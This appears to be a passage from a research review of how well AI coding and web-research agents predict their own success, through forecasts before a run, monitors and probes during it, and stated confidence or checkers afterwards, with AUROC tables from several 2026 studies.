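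Agents are mostly poor at forecasting their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of solving each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The models could read the project's files but could not change or run anything. The AUROC was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence intervals for the Claude and GPT models ran from about 0.5 to nearly 0.8. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, but it solved only 22% of the tasks.

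Smaller models may be more overconfident than large ones. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares models' forecasts of success, made before they start a set of command-line tasks. The average forecast exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. All three gaps were slightly larger on a harder set of tasks.

### Reading a run in progress

A monitor that reads the run as it happens can use information that was unavailable to any earlier forecast, such as signs that the agent is repeating itself or has misunderstood an error message. It is hard to show that such a monitor detects failing runs and not just hard tasks.

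Shi and Assunção trained predictors to predict whether a run would fail from its first 10, 20 or 40 steps. Most were logistic regressions on word counts, and a few were fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. None received the issue's text or the agent's name. The table compares one predictor with scores that ignore what the agent did, on the 2,840 runs still in progress at step 20. The last two columns cover pairs of runs on the same issue in which one model succeeded and the other failed.

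| Score | AUROC, all runs | Same issue, stronger model succeeded | Same issue, weaker model succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' failure rate on the issue | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model's overall failure rate | 0.567 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Both | 0.929 | 0.869 | 0.317 |
| Word counts from the run so far | 0.630 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

The predictor had mostly learned to recognise text written by weaker models. It scored below 0.5 when the weaker model succeeded, whereas a predictor that recognised signs of trouble in the run should have scored above 0.5 in both of the last two columns. Adding the predictor's score to issue difficulty and model ability changed the AUROC by −0.001. For all 18 versions of the predictor, the 90% confidence interval for the change lay within 0.02 of zero.

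Only the method that scored 0.62 could be applied to a new issue, so 0.92 and 0.62 should not be read as a comparison of two usable methods. The predictors were also quite simple, and a stronger language model that knew what the agent was supposed to do might find signs that word counts miss.

In this experiment, each model tried each issue once, so no model had both a successful and a failed run on the same issue. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used repeated runs to compare successes and failures on the same task. For three Llama 3 models, the AUROC within a task was 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five, 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through twenty turns.

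Access to the model's activations did not help much either. Probes on Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, applied in the first ten turns, averaged an AUROC of about 0.51 within a task. The experiment on Laguna-XS.2 was large enough to rule out an AUROC above roughly 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

Failed runs also seem harder to recognise in stronger models. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones on the same task had a rank correlation of −0.66 with the model's capability. It was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Each model's figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of around 0.08, because on average only about 29 tasks per model had both a success and a failure. The overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance, and it also appears in the Llama models, where the AUROC after ten turns was 0.636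 for the 8B model and 0.569 for the 405B. This may be because weak agents fail in obvious ways, such as getting stuck in a loop, while a strong agent's failed run looks much like a successful one.

Early monitors are still far from good enough to decide when to stop a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed Laguna-XS.2's runs with artificial monitors of different quality. Stopping runs early let the agent solve more tasks on the same budget only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

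An agent can also report its own confidence as it works. *Last Step Matters* tests this on research tasks, in which an agent makes up to 80 searches and page visits to answer a difficult question. Each of the five models tried every question eight times. The table gives the AUROC of the model's stated confidence, averaged over three benchmarks:

| Model (total parameters) | Success rate | 20% of run | 50% | 70% | Completion |
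|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (27B) | 41% | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (122B) | 39% | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| GLM-4.7 (355B) | 38% | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (671B) | 50% | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.876 |
| Kimi K2.6 (1T) | 62% | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.647 | 0.820 |

Among the models compared, Kimi K2.6's confidence was the most informative at every stage before completion but the least informative at the end. Its confidence rose from 0.671 at the halfway point to 0.820 at completion. The paper does not establish a link between early AUROC and either model size or success rate.

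The AUROC followed the same pattern when Qwen3.5-122B-A10B was asked about its confidence in a different way. In the main experiment, the model rated how likely its next search was to turn up useful information. That wording may have made early confidence look less useful than it is, because a good search can still be part of a failed run. With the other wording, the model instead estimated the chance that its current approach would lead to the right answer.

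*Last Step Matters* offers the explanation that agents keep changing direction, and that confidence in a line of search is a poor predictor of whether the final answer is correct if the agent later abandons that line. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction, and the average was 8.5. For GLM-4.7 on questions of medium difficulty, confidence had an AUROC of 0.539 just before the last change and 0.821 five steps after it. This supports the explanation, but a live monitor could not use the result directly, because there is no way to tell during a run which change will be the last.

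The same problem affects any measurement at a fixed percentage of a run, since nobody knows in advance how long the run will be. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested a predictor a quarter of the way through each run and got an AUROC of 0.630. When they tested it after a fixed number of turns instead, which gave it a similar amount to read, the AUROC fell to 0.566, so part of the higher score came from information about the run's final length.

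Confidence was more informative on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Halfway through a run, the AUROC was between 0.655 and 0.781 for the three models tested. *Last Step Matters* suggests that confidence is more informative here because commands change files, which makes it harder to start again in a new direction. That may be part of the reason, but for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B the AUROC was already 0.760 a fifth of the way through and only 0.781 at the halfway point. Much of the signal could therefore come from recognising early which tasks are hard.

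On longer programming tasks, seeing more of the run did not reliably improve predictions of success. Kaddour and colleagues asked models to estimate their chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 for Gemini 3 Pro, fell from 0.62 to 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5 and stayed near 0.53 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The GPT and Claude models usually became less confident as they went on, but their confidence fell by about the same amount in successful and failed runs.

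### Judging the finished run

After the run, the predictor can check the result. This made a large difference on the research tasks, where the average AUROC of stated confidence rose from at most 0.60 halfway through to 0.85 at completion. Recognising hard questions can't explain most of that rise, since the agents had the question from the start.

The probabilities were still much too high, with the agents' confidence averaging 65% at completion and an expected calibration error of 0.34. But they ranked runs well enough to help decide when to try again. *Last Step Matters* compares restarting after a finished run with low confidence against pausing to reconsider whenever confidence drops during the run. Restarting gave higher accuracy with a similar number of steps, for both models tested and on all three benchmarks.

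Kaddour and colleagues also showed each model a proposed code change and asked whether it solved the issue. The AUROCs were 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. These are all slightly lower than for the forecasts made before the run, but with 100 tasks the differences are too small to be conclusive. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the model less critical. Asking the models to look for bugs raised the AUROC to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini, but did not raise it for GPT.

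On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, confidence at completion had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87. The agents had seen the output of their own commands, while the models reviewing code changes could read files but not run tests. This may explain much of the difference, although the tasks and models also differed.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* also reports results for ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on SWE-bench Verified, where the agents could use tools throughout. Only four (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) predicted their success significantly better after submitting a solution than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

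A checker's score can also reflect the difficulty of the problem rather than the quality of the attempt. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) trained checkers for single programs written by Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. The checkers worked across benchmarks largely because they identified problems on which the model tends to fail. They had limited ability to rank several attempts at the same problem. Such a checker can help a user decide which problems need testing, but it is much less useful for choosing which attempt to keep.
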